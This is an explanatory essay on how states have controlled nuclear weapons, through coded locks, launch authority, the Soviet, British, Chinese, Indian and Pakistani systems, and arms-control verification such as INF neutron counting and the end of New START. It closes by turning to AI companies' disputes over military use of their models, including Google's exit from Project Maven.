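NSAM 160 covered weapons for NATO commands, which left out most of America's long-range forces. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (United States Department of Defense, 1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision on PALs for the Minuteman, a new missile kept in underground silos, until they had a feasibility report. Missile submarines went without an external code for much longer. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, finds that some crews were technically able to launch without contact with the national leadership until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded control device to all its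 submarine missiles. Submarines had been the exception partly because they are hard to reach by radio when submerged, so a crew that depended on a message to launch might never receive it.

### Allies without a veto

The locks determined who could make a bomb in Europe work, but they gave allies no say over when the United States would use one. Britain had once had such a say under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the two countries agreed not to use atomic weapons against a third party without each other's consent. The agreement lapsed in 1946, and when Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950 to get a new promise, Truman offered only his "desire" to keep Britain informed. As Knight-Boyle shows, later agreements were more detailed but still did not guarantee consultation. Eisenhower promised in 1958 to take every possible step to consult Britain, depending on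 the circumstances. In NATO's 1962 Athens guidelines, the United States and Britain promised to consult the allies "if time permits".

About a hundred American nuclear bombs are still in Europe, according to outside estimates. American personnel guard them in peacetime, and pilots from Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands train to drop them. NATO says that such a mission would need political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. A host government could also refuse to let its aircraft take off, but it could not stop the president from using a different weapon.

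### The eight zeros

The best-known story about American nuclear codes is that the code for Minuteman missiles was 00000000 for years. It comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. The National Park Service dates his Air Force service to 1972–74. When the story resurfaced in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military for an explanation. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

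Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. The edition in force in June 1973 instructed crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and included a photograph of the panel with every switch at zero. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position that crews would change before a launch. A crew member turned a separate switch, and the panel sent the missiles whatever code the switches already showed. Blair says that he and thousands of other crew members could confirm this.

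The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 is stronger evidence against the denial. It describes a programme called Rivet Save, which removed the enabling code from the launch centres and installed new panels that could unlock the missiles only after the crew received a code from outside. The crews must therefore have had the code before the programme removed it. A checklist from March 1978 includes a step for entering an unlock code, and Blair says no earlier edition had this step.

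Blair's account of the early 1970s is therefore convincing, and the Air Force's denial looks misleading at best. His evidence for the 1960s is less direct, since the manual he quotes on the zeros dates from after he joined. Even with the zeros, one officer could not start a war alone, because two crew members still had to turn their keys. The launch system was also separate from any PAL in a warhead. But until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to launch, and orders and training kept them from doing so.

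The change came from Strategic Air Command's effort to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would then have to serve more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. This meant relaxing the two-person rule, and the command installed a real lock to compensate.

### From the president to the crew

The president's exclusive right to order nuclear use is older than the locks on the weapons, but it did not exist when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Truman knew of the plan and did not object, but the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's part as "noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported in a memorandum that a third bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was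 not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President".

Truman wanted sole authority over nuclear weapons to prevent any further use that was not absolutely necessary. Knight-Boyle argues that the reasoning has since reversed, and that officials now defend sole authority mainly because one person can respond to an attack faster than a committee. Presidents have also taken back the advance permissions that their predecessors gave commanders. The last formal permission appears to have ended in 1992, when the head of North American air defence lost his authority to use low-yield weapons.

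According to Knight-Boyle, if satellites detected missiles heading for the United States, officers at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at North American air defence would assess the warning. They would bring in more senior people and eventually the president, who might have less than ten minutes to decide. A military aide who is always near him carries the football, a briefcase containing prepared strike options and communications equipment. The president would identify himself to a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, by reading from a card called the biscuit.

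People often call what is on that card "the nuclear codes", but it only proves who is speaking and does not unlock any weapon. The command centre would then turn his decision into a coded message of about 150 characters, containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that the crews need. It could send this message within about a minute.

The crews would check the message against codes in their own safes. On a submarine, launching reportedly takes four people, and the missiles would be ready about fifteen minutes after the order arrived. Silo crews could fire in as little as two minutes. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a Minuteman to cocking a pistol. The crew must then cast a "launch vote" to fire it. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five crews of two, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. This is a compromise between preventing unauthorised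 launches and ensuring that valid orders are carried out. No crew can fire alone, but the missiles would still launch if three crews refused, and the destruction of a few launch centres would not block a valid order.

The president therefore has the right to order a launch but depends on crews to carry it out. The crews have no right to launch on their own, and they have not held the whole code since 1977 in the silos and 1997 at sea. It is less clear whether anyone in between could stop a bad order. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that the secretary of defense is mainly an adviser whom a determined president could bypass, as former secretary William Perry has confirmed. At a Senate hearing in 2017, attention turned to the head of Strategic Command, who would have to help carry out an order.

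Robert Kehler, a former holder of that post, told Knight-Boyle that a president starting a nuclear war without any crisis was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". If no attack were incoming, officers would have more time to question an order, and they must refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Wellerstein is less reassured because, in his view, the officers who testified treated the problem as a narrow question about the law of war and had no formal procedure for handling a president who insisted. He also doubts that a dangerous order would look obviously insane, since it might be a terrible decision made in a real crisis with the support of some advisers.

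### The Soviet system

Wellerstein judges that in practically every nuclear-armed state one leader has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. National systems differ more further down the chain of command, where the evidence is also weaker. The United States has published far more about its system than any other nuclear power. Some Soviet party and military records are open, but much of what else is known about the Soviet system comes from the memories of retired officers and engineers.

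Soviet leaders at first relied on keeping warheads apart from the forces that would fire them, instead of on locks. In the early years, the ministry that made the weapons also stored them. Around the end of the 1950s the job passed to the 12th Main Directorate, a separate organisation within the defence ministry, whose troops still guard Russia's warheads. This system worked best when the weapons were on Soviet territory.

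In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, along with about a hundred smaller warheads for battlefield rockets, coastal cruise missiles and bombers. When American planners considered an invasion, they did not know how many of these smaller weapons were on the island. As far as anyone knows, the weapons had no coded locks. Custodial troops held the warheads in separate storage, but General Issa Pliyev, 9,000 kilometres from Moscow, commanded both these troops and the units that would fire the weapons.

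Declassified Soviet records show that the leadership considered letting Pliyev use battlefield nuclear weapons against a landing if he lost contact with Moscow. An order to that effect was drafted in September 1962, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. A Soviet general later said that Khrushchev had given Pliyev such permission orally, but no document confirms this. On 22 October, as Kennedy prepared to announce a blockade, Moscow told Pliyev to repel an invasion with everything except the nuclear weapons. It repeated the ban on 27 October. The weapons were not used, but no physical device would have prevented their use if American troops had landed and the radio link had failed.

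On the same day, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Its crew had been out of touch with Moscow, and the air on board was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. By Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was travelling on the submarine, helped calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced.

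American records document the pursuit and the charges. Accounts of what happened in the control room come from a few men's recollections, and another captain from the flotilla doubted Orlov's version. The captains also disagreed about their orders. Some remembered a strict requirement for permission from Moscow, while others remembered a verbal hint that they could fire if an attack damaged the hull. The evidence does not establish the popular claim that one man's vote saved the world. It is well established that the torpedo was aboard an isolated submarine, and there is no sign that firing it required a code from Moscow.

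The Soviet Union introduced coded launch controls for its long-range missiles over the following two decades. By the mid-1980s the leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase called the Cheget. According to most accounts, the leader's briefcase transmits permission, and the General Staff issues the launch order with the codes to unlock the weapons. Outsiders do not know for certain whether the other two officials must agree, or whether the General Staff could physically launch without the leader. During the attempted coup of August 1991, plotters including the defence minister, who had his own briefcase, cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his communications for three days.

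Soviet engineers also built Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the leaders before they could respond. According to retired Soviet officers and designers who have discussed it, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff failed, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch special rockets that would broadcast the firing order to missiles across the country. These sources say the designers considered a fully automatic version and the leadership rejected it, though Western writers often call Perimeter the "dead hand" and describe it as a machine that would launch by itself. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but outsiders can only infer how it works today.

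The United States had given people a similar instruction from 1957 until 1968, according to Knight-Boyle. Standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and he did. Perimeter may have made the Soviet system safer in one respect, because a leader who was confident of retaliation after his death had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

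### Britain, China and India

Britain handles the same problem with written instructions. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each missile submarine, and the navy locks each letter in a safe aboard. A captain would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. Former officials say the usual choices are to retaliate, to hold fire, to let the captain decide or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The government confirms that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves office.

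In normal circumstances only the British prime minister can authorise a launch, and the order would reach the submarine as an authenticated message. But the government acknowledged in 2007 that its warheads have no PALs, so it trusts submarine crews not to launch without authorisation. The navy had resisted such locks since the 1960s, partly because it thought they insulted officers who could be trusted to obey. The Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, needed a simple key rather than a code from outside.

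China has relied more on storing warheads apart from their missiles. Foreign analysts infer from satellite images and Chinese military writings that most warheads have traditionally been in central storage. According to China's defence white papers, the nuclear missile force is directly under the Central Military Commission, the party body, led by Xi Jinping, that commands the armed forces. These analysts do not know whether Xi could order nuclear use alone or would need other party leaders to agree, or what kind of locks the weapons have. The storage arrangement may be changing, because submarines on patrol have to carry their warheads and the American government assesses that China is preparing to launch some silo missiles on warning of an attack.

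India published the outline of its system in January 2003. Its Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, led by the prime minister, which alone can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council, led by the national security adviser, which advises the Political Council and carries out its decisions. Interviews and scholarship suggest that for many years civilian scientists kept the nuclear cores while the armed forces kept the missiles and aircraft, so that no single organisation had a complete weapon in peacetime, much as in the United States before 1951. India's submarines, and newer missiles that it stores in sealed canisters, probably make this separation harder to keep.

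### Pakistan's change of command

Pakistan also gives authority to a committee that the prime minister chairs, the National Command Authority, but the army has always had the most control over the weapons in practice. The system changed substantially in 2025 and 2026. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, with authority over the navy and air force. It also created a National Strategic Command to manage the nuclear forces. Under a law published by The Gazette of Pakistan (2025), the prime minister appoints that command's head from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation.

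The first commander, General Aamer Raza, took up the post in July 2026. On 20 August the National Assembly passed amendments to the law on the National Command Authority. Associated Press of Pakistan's *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026) describes them as bringing the law into line with the constitution. The Senate also passed them, according to News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026). Abbasi's *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* reports that the chief of defence forces replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs throughout the law, and that the head of the new command also gets a seat on the authority.

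Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) raises the concern that Munir gains full command of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the stockpile. A commentary in Asia Times counters that the prime minister still chairs the authority, that the division remains its secretariat, and that centralised control is unchanged. The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command* also describes the authority as having the final say over use.

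Both sides may be right, because they are describing different parts of control. The formal right to order use has stayed where it was, but management of the weapons and influence over who commands them have moved closer to one officer. Pakistan's system has not become more civilian, though it may have become more centralised. Pakistani officials say their weapons have code locks, but no outsider has been able to confirm this. The published laws cannot show whether a battlefield commander would have a usable weapon in a war with India.

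### The price of central control

Fitting the locks was cheap. Wiesner called the sums "relatively small", and $23.4 million was a small part of a defence budget of about $50 billion. The larger problem was that a locked weapon is only as reliable as the link to whoever has the code. A government that keeps the codes in the capital has to pay for warning satellites, protected command posts, airborne relays and radios that can reach a submarine. It also has to persuade its officers that the message will get through. American officers resisted relying on such a link for years, and allies had to accept weapons on their soil that they could not use without American consent.

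Other governments faced the same trade-off between preventing unauthorised launches and being able to retaliate, but chose differently, even with almost identical equipment. Britain's submarines carry Trident missiles from a pool shared with the United States. An American crew needs a code from outside the submarine to fire them, but a British crew does not. If the British government has been destroyed, the captain has a letter containing the prime minister's instructions.

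## 1946 to 2026: arms control between states that owned the weapons

Locks, codes and standing orders help a government control its own forces. In an arms control agreement, the government also makes a promise to its rivals, who need a way to check that it keeps the promise (verification). It can keep the promise only if it controls whatever the agreement limits. The main nuclear treaties mostly limited things that governments owned or did themselves and that outsiders could count or detect, such as missiles, silos and test explosions. A few smaller agreements depended on leaders' ability to restrain their forces and speak for them in a crisis.

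### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with the first American proposal for controlling nuclear technology. An international authority, instead of national governments, would control uranium from the mine onwards and own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. Its inspectors would search for secret plants, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations.

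Baruch's plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a State Department study from earlier in 1946. The report questioned whether inspectors could police plants run by individual countries. The same plant could make reactor fuel or weapons material, and inspectors would have to guess which its owners intended. If only the international authority could legally run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

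The Soviet Union would have had to let foreign managers run its mines and factories, while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then setting up controls. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects historians' and analysts' explanations for the failure, including early Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, which was a reasonable suspicion given the order of the steps.

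After that, the nuclear powers bargained over weapons that each of them would go on owning.

### The test ban and the number of inspections

By the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as an opportunity for spying. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

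*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no scientist had calculated either number. Each reflected a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept. Scientists could estimate how small an explosion their instruments would detect, but not how small a secret test could be and still matter. Some of the technical arguments were also open-ended, including the one over decoupling, which meant muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, the cost of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that the cheat would overcome these difficulties, while supporters stressed how hard that would be.

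The three governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed in August 1963. The treaty included no inspections and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where explosions leave radioactive debris or other signs that a rival can detect from a distance. Compliance was straightforward because only governments had bombs to test, and a leader could stop a test during the months of official preparation it needed. The US Senate also had to consent, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

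An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. Governments included much of this work in a 1996 treaty, which has never entered into force.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to new owners. It recognised the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and they promised not to pass weapons to anyone else. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

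Safeguards work much like an audit. A government declares all the nuclear material in the country, and its plants record what arrives, what leaves and what remains. IAEA inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. The agency estimates that someone could make a bomb from about eight kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If material is missing and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

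The treaty covers all peaceful nuclear activity under a state's jurisdiction, whether or not the government owns the material. Private companies run many of the world's reactors and some of its fuel plants. A government can make a promise on their behalf as long as it can compel them to keep records and admit inspectors.

An audit of declared material can easily miss what a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had run a large secret programme, partly at a site that the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the agency's members agreed on a model additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, but only in states that accept it.

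The treaty also depended on a bargain between the superpowers. According to a study that Hatz reviews, they could agree only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA has never counted the warheads of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

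### Counting launchers and missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range weapons by counting what satellites could photograph. An interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. The United States was then fitting several warheads to each missile, so its arsenal kept growing under the freeze.

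Later treaties counted more things and allowed more intrusive checks.

| Agreement | In force | What it limited | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Missile launchers | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| SALT II | Never | Launchers, bombers and missiles with several warheads | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| INF | 1988–2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (limit of zero) | Satellites, data exchanges and, until 2001, inspections |
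| START I | 1994–2009 | Missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to each type | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | Deployed strategic warheads | None of its own |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and all launchers | Satellites, data exchanges and, until 2020, inspections |

States that detected a violation still had to decide how to respond. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that detection had not deterred the Soviet Union from building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which breached a 1972 treaty on missile defences, or the SS-25, a new missile that breached SALT II. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation. The missile was more debatable, because Moscow called it an upgrade of an older model, which SALT II would have allowed.

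The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other watch. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, includes an inventory by base and by type. The United States declared 859 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,752. The negotiators wrote counting rules to prevent arguments. If one missile of a type had a range the treaty banned, every missile of that type was treated as having one. The longest stage of a dismantled missile counted as a whole missile, and so did a launch canister of a banned type unless its owner could prove that no such missile was inside.

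Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the five after that, for a total of 185. Once inspectors named a site, the host country had one hour to halt missile movements there and nine hours to bring the inspectors to the site. Only the escorts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print.

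The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also needed the consent of other governments. American missiles were in Britain, Italy, Belgium and West Germany, and there was a base for them in the Netherlands, so all five countries had to agree to admit Soviet inspectors. West Germany also owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States kept the warheads. When the Soviet Union asked to include those warheads, the United States refused to negotiate over another country's systems. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then announced, in a declaration outside the treaty, that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs.

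The United States and the Soviet Union could carry out the INF Treaty because their armed forces owned the missiles, launchers and bases. By the end of May 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Soviet inspectors also monitored the gates of a private company's plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Hercules depended on government contracts, so the US government could readily offer its plant for inspection.

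### An SS-20 in an SS-25 canister

The Soviet SS-20 was the main reason for the INF negotiations. It was mobile and easy to hide, carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach Western Europe from deep inside the Soviet Union. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but did not cover the single-warhead SS-25, because its range of 10,500 kilometres exceeded the treaty's upper limit. The Soviet Union intended to keep building the SS-25.

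The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles both travelled in sealed canisters on large vehicles. Their first stages were physically similar and their canisters were similar in size and weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer, but a closed canister hid these differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the missiles "externally identical", which is too strong given these differences.

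American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union would hide banned SS-20 missiles in SS-25 canisters. The Soviet Union had said that it would turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, so the hidden missiles might have stayed where they were.

The checks depended on where the missiles were. At the Votkinsk factory, which assembled the SS-25 and had assembled the SS-20, up to 30 Americans could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter, but they could not go inside. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and could use an imaging machine to measure the length and diameter of a canister's contents. They could have a canister opened eight times a year. At SS-25 bases that had never held SS-20s, the United States could ask for a display. The Soviet Union then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles out so that satellites could photograph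 them.

At the converted bases, inspectors counted neutrons. The plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off fast neutrons, which pass through the wall of a canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out how the two sides turned this into a test:

1. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured real missiles at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
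2. In December 1989 the two governments agreed on a procedure. At a converted base, inspectors would set up the detector outside each canister while their hosts watched, and both sides would record the results.
3. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed as one that the treaty did not cover.
4. If it differed by more than 50 per cent, the hosts had to open the canister and show what was inside.
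5. After all the measurements, inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened anyway.

The two missiles carried different warheads, which is a good reason to measure real missiles instead of relying on a calculation. If all the warheads had been alike, three would have given off about three times as many neutrons as one, so a margin of 50 per cent would have been more than enough to distinguish them.

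The random opening made up for a weakness in the neutron test, which could indicate the number of warheads but not the type of missile, so an SS-20 carrying only one warhead might have passed. If a base had nine canisters, as many SS-20 bases did, and one held such a missile, opening one canister at random would have given inspectors a one in nine chance of finding a hidden missile, or one in three if there were three. Repeated visits would have made a larger force spread over many bases very hard to hide.

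The test also protected Soviet secrets, because a neutron count taken outside a canister showed roughly how many warheads were inside but very little about their design. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, notes that the count was the only INF check that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The treaty did not require either country to destroy its warheads, and each could remove them before destroying a missile.

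The system still needed some goodwill. During a dispute at Votkinsk in March 1990, the Soviet Defence Ministry was fining the factory for late deliveries. The Moscow Times (2015) recounts that the Soviets told the Americans the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half joking, whether they would help to pay. Washington had delegated the decision to the American site commander, who asked the Soviets to open a canister as the closest substitute for a scan. Even a state factory had its own interests, but the ministry fining it was part of the government that had signed the treaty.

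### When the owner changed

The Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991. It ceased to exist five months later, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1992 all four states joined START I, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to give up the weapons and join the NPT. Ukraine had physical custody of well over a thousand warheads for a time, but Moscow kept the launch codes and so controlled whether they could be used. The last warheads in the three states went to Russia in 1996. The United States also treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the INF Treaty, and six of them had sites to inspect.

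Inspectors reused the INF neutron detector under START I for the opposite purpose. It would confirm that air-launched cruise missiles declared non-nuclear had no nuclear warheads, according to a report on the equipment by McNeilly and Rothstein. New START inspectors later used the same kind of measurement on other objects that their hosts declared non-nuclear, Sandia Lab News reported.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

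During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, usually called the hotline. Each side wrote in its own language, which left less room for misunderstanding than a hurried conversation through interpreters. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain the movements of their fleets.

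In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each would notify the other at once if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion, or if its warning system detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of war. Each would also announce in advance any test missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other country.

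Neither agreement limited the number of weapons or provided for inspections, and neither needed the Senate's approval. Both depended on a leader who gave an assurance knowing what his forces were doing and being able to stop them, which was much harder to check. In October 1962 a hotline would not have helped Khrushchev restrain the submarine B-59, because Moscow had lost contact with it. The American promise to guard against unauthorised use also rested partly on trust in silo crews, who still held their own enabling codes in the early 1970s.

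The treaties that limited weapon numbers did not depend on launch authority in this way. A submarine missile counted the same whether or not its crew could fire it without a code from outside. To comply, a government needed its officers to obey orders to stop a test, fill in a silo or cut up a missile. Loose launch authority made accidental war more likely, but it did not make missiles harder to count.

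### The Khan network

Eoin McNamara writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments keep nuclear weapons under lock and key, with rare illicit exceptions. This is true of finished weapons, but governments have been less able to control the knowledge and equipment for making them. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company involved in a European uranium enrichment project. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and later headed the country's main enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a warhead design.

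A. Q. Khan's network used private firms and middlemen in several countries. In October 2003 American and allied authorities diverted a German-owned ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Many of the countries involved were NPT members with export controls, but the suppliers divided the work so that a single order could look like ordinary engineering. Officials often did not recognise the trade or lacked the legal powers to stop it.

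Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said that he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him directly. If Khan was telling the truth, the state had failed to control the head of one of its most sensitive laboratories. If senior officers had approved the sales, as many outsiders suspect, the state was spreading the technology. Pakistan was not a party to the NPT, so it was not bound by the treaty.

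In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring or trading in nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. The resolution does not provide inspectors to enforce those laws.

### The end of New START

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Its inspections had stopped in 2001, after the thirteen years the treaty allowed. That left New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western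 support for Ukraine, but he said that Russia would keep to the limits (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*).

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

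Strategic nuclear weapons have gone without a treaty cap before, because the SALT I interim agreement expired in 1977 and SALT II never came into force. The Federation of American Scientists is therefore not quite right when it calls the current gap the first since 1972 in *The Aftermath*. For much of the decade after SALT I expired, the superpowers kept roughly to the limits in both agreements through political promises alone, until the United States abandoned those limits in 1986. Informal restraint can last for years, but either side can end it without notice. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned the Senate in February 2026 that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might be able to add them faster.

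The United States wants a new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. In an October 2026 interview, Trump said talks with both countries were under way, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Трамп* notes that he gave no details. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported in November that he was expected to raise the subject with Xi and Putin at a summit in Shenzhen, and that Beijing was still reluctant to take part. China argues that the United States and Russia should make cuts first because together they have about 86 per cent of the world's warheads. All three governments own their missiles and could carry out a limit if they accepted one, but they disagree about which weapons it should cover and who should move first.

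## 2017 to 2026: companies build military AI and dispute its terms of use

The governments that signed nuclear treaties owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but the most capable AI models belong to private companies, and armed forces are only some of their customers. Such a company can attach conditions to a sale, and several have done so since 2018. The biggest dispute was between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It went to two federal courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

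### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted machine-learning software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Technology companies had much of the expertise, so the Pentagon hired several, including Google as a subcontractor. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and that the work was for "non-offensive" uses.

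Many Google employees learned of the contract in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. The protesters argued that software for analysing drone video would eventually help choose people to kill. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

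After Google left Maven, other contractors took over, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir. In 2024 Palantir won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sensors on one map and helps staff find targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's refusal probably delayed the Pentagon somewhat, but it was less serious than a refusal by a supplier with few competitors, because several firms could write this kind of software.

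### Companies drop their bans

Over the next few years most of the large AI companies abandoned their general bans on military work. OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024, though it still banned using its products to develop weapons. That November Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama licence. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together. Defence work was a business opportunity, and the war in Ukraine and competition with China had made it more respectable in the industry.

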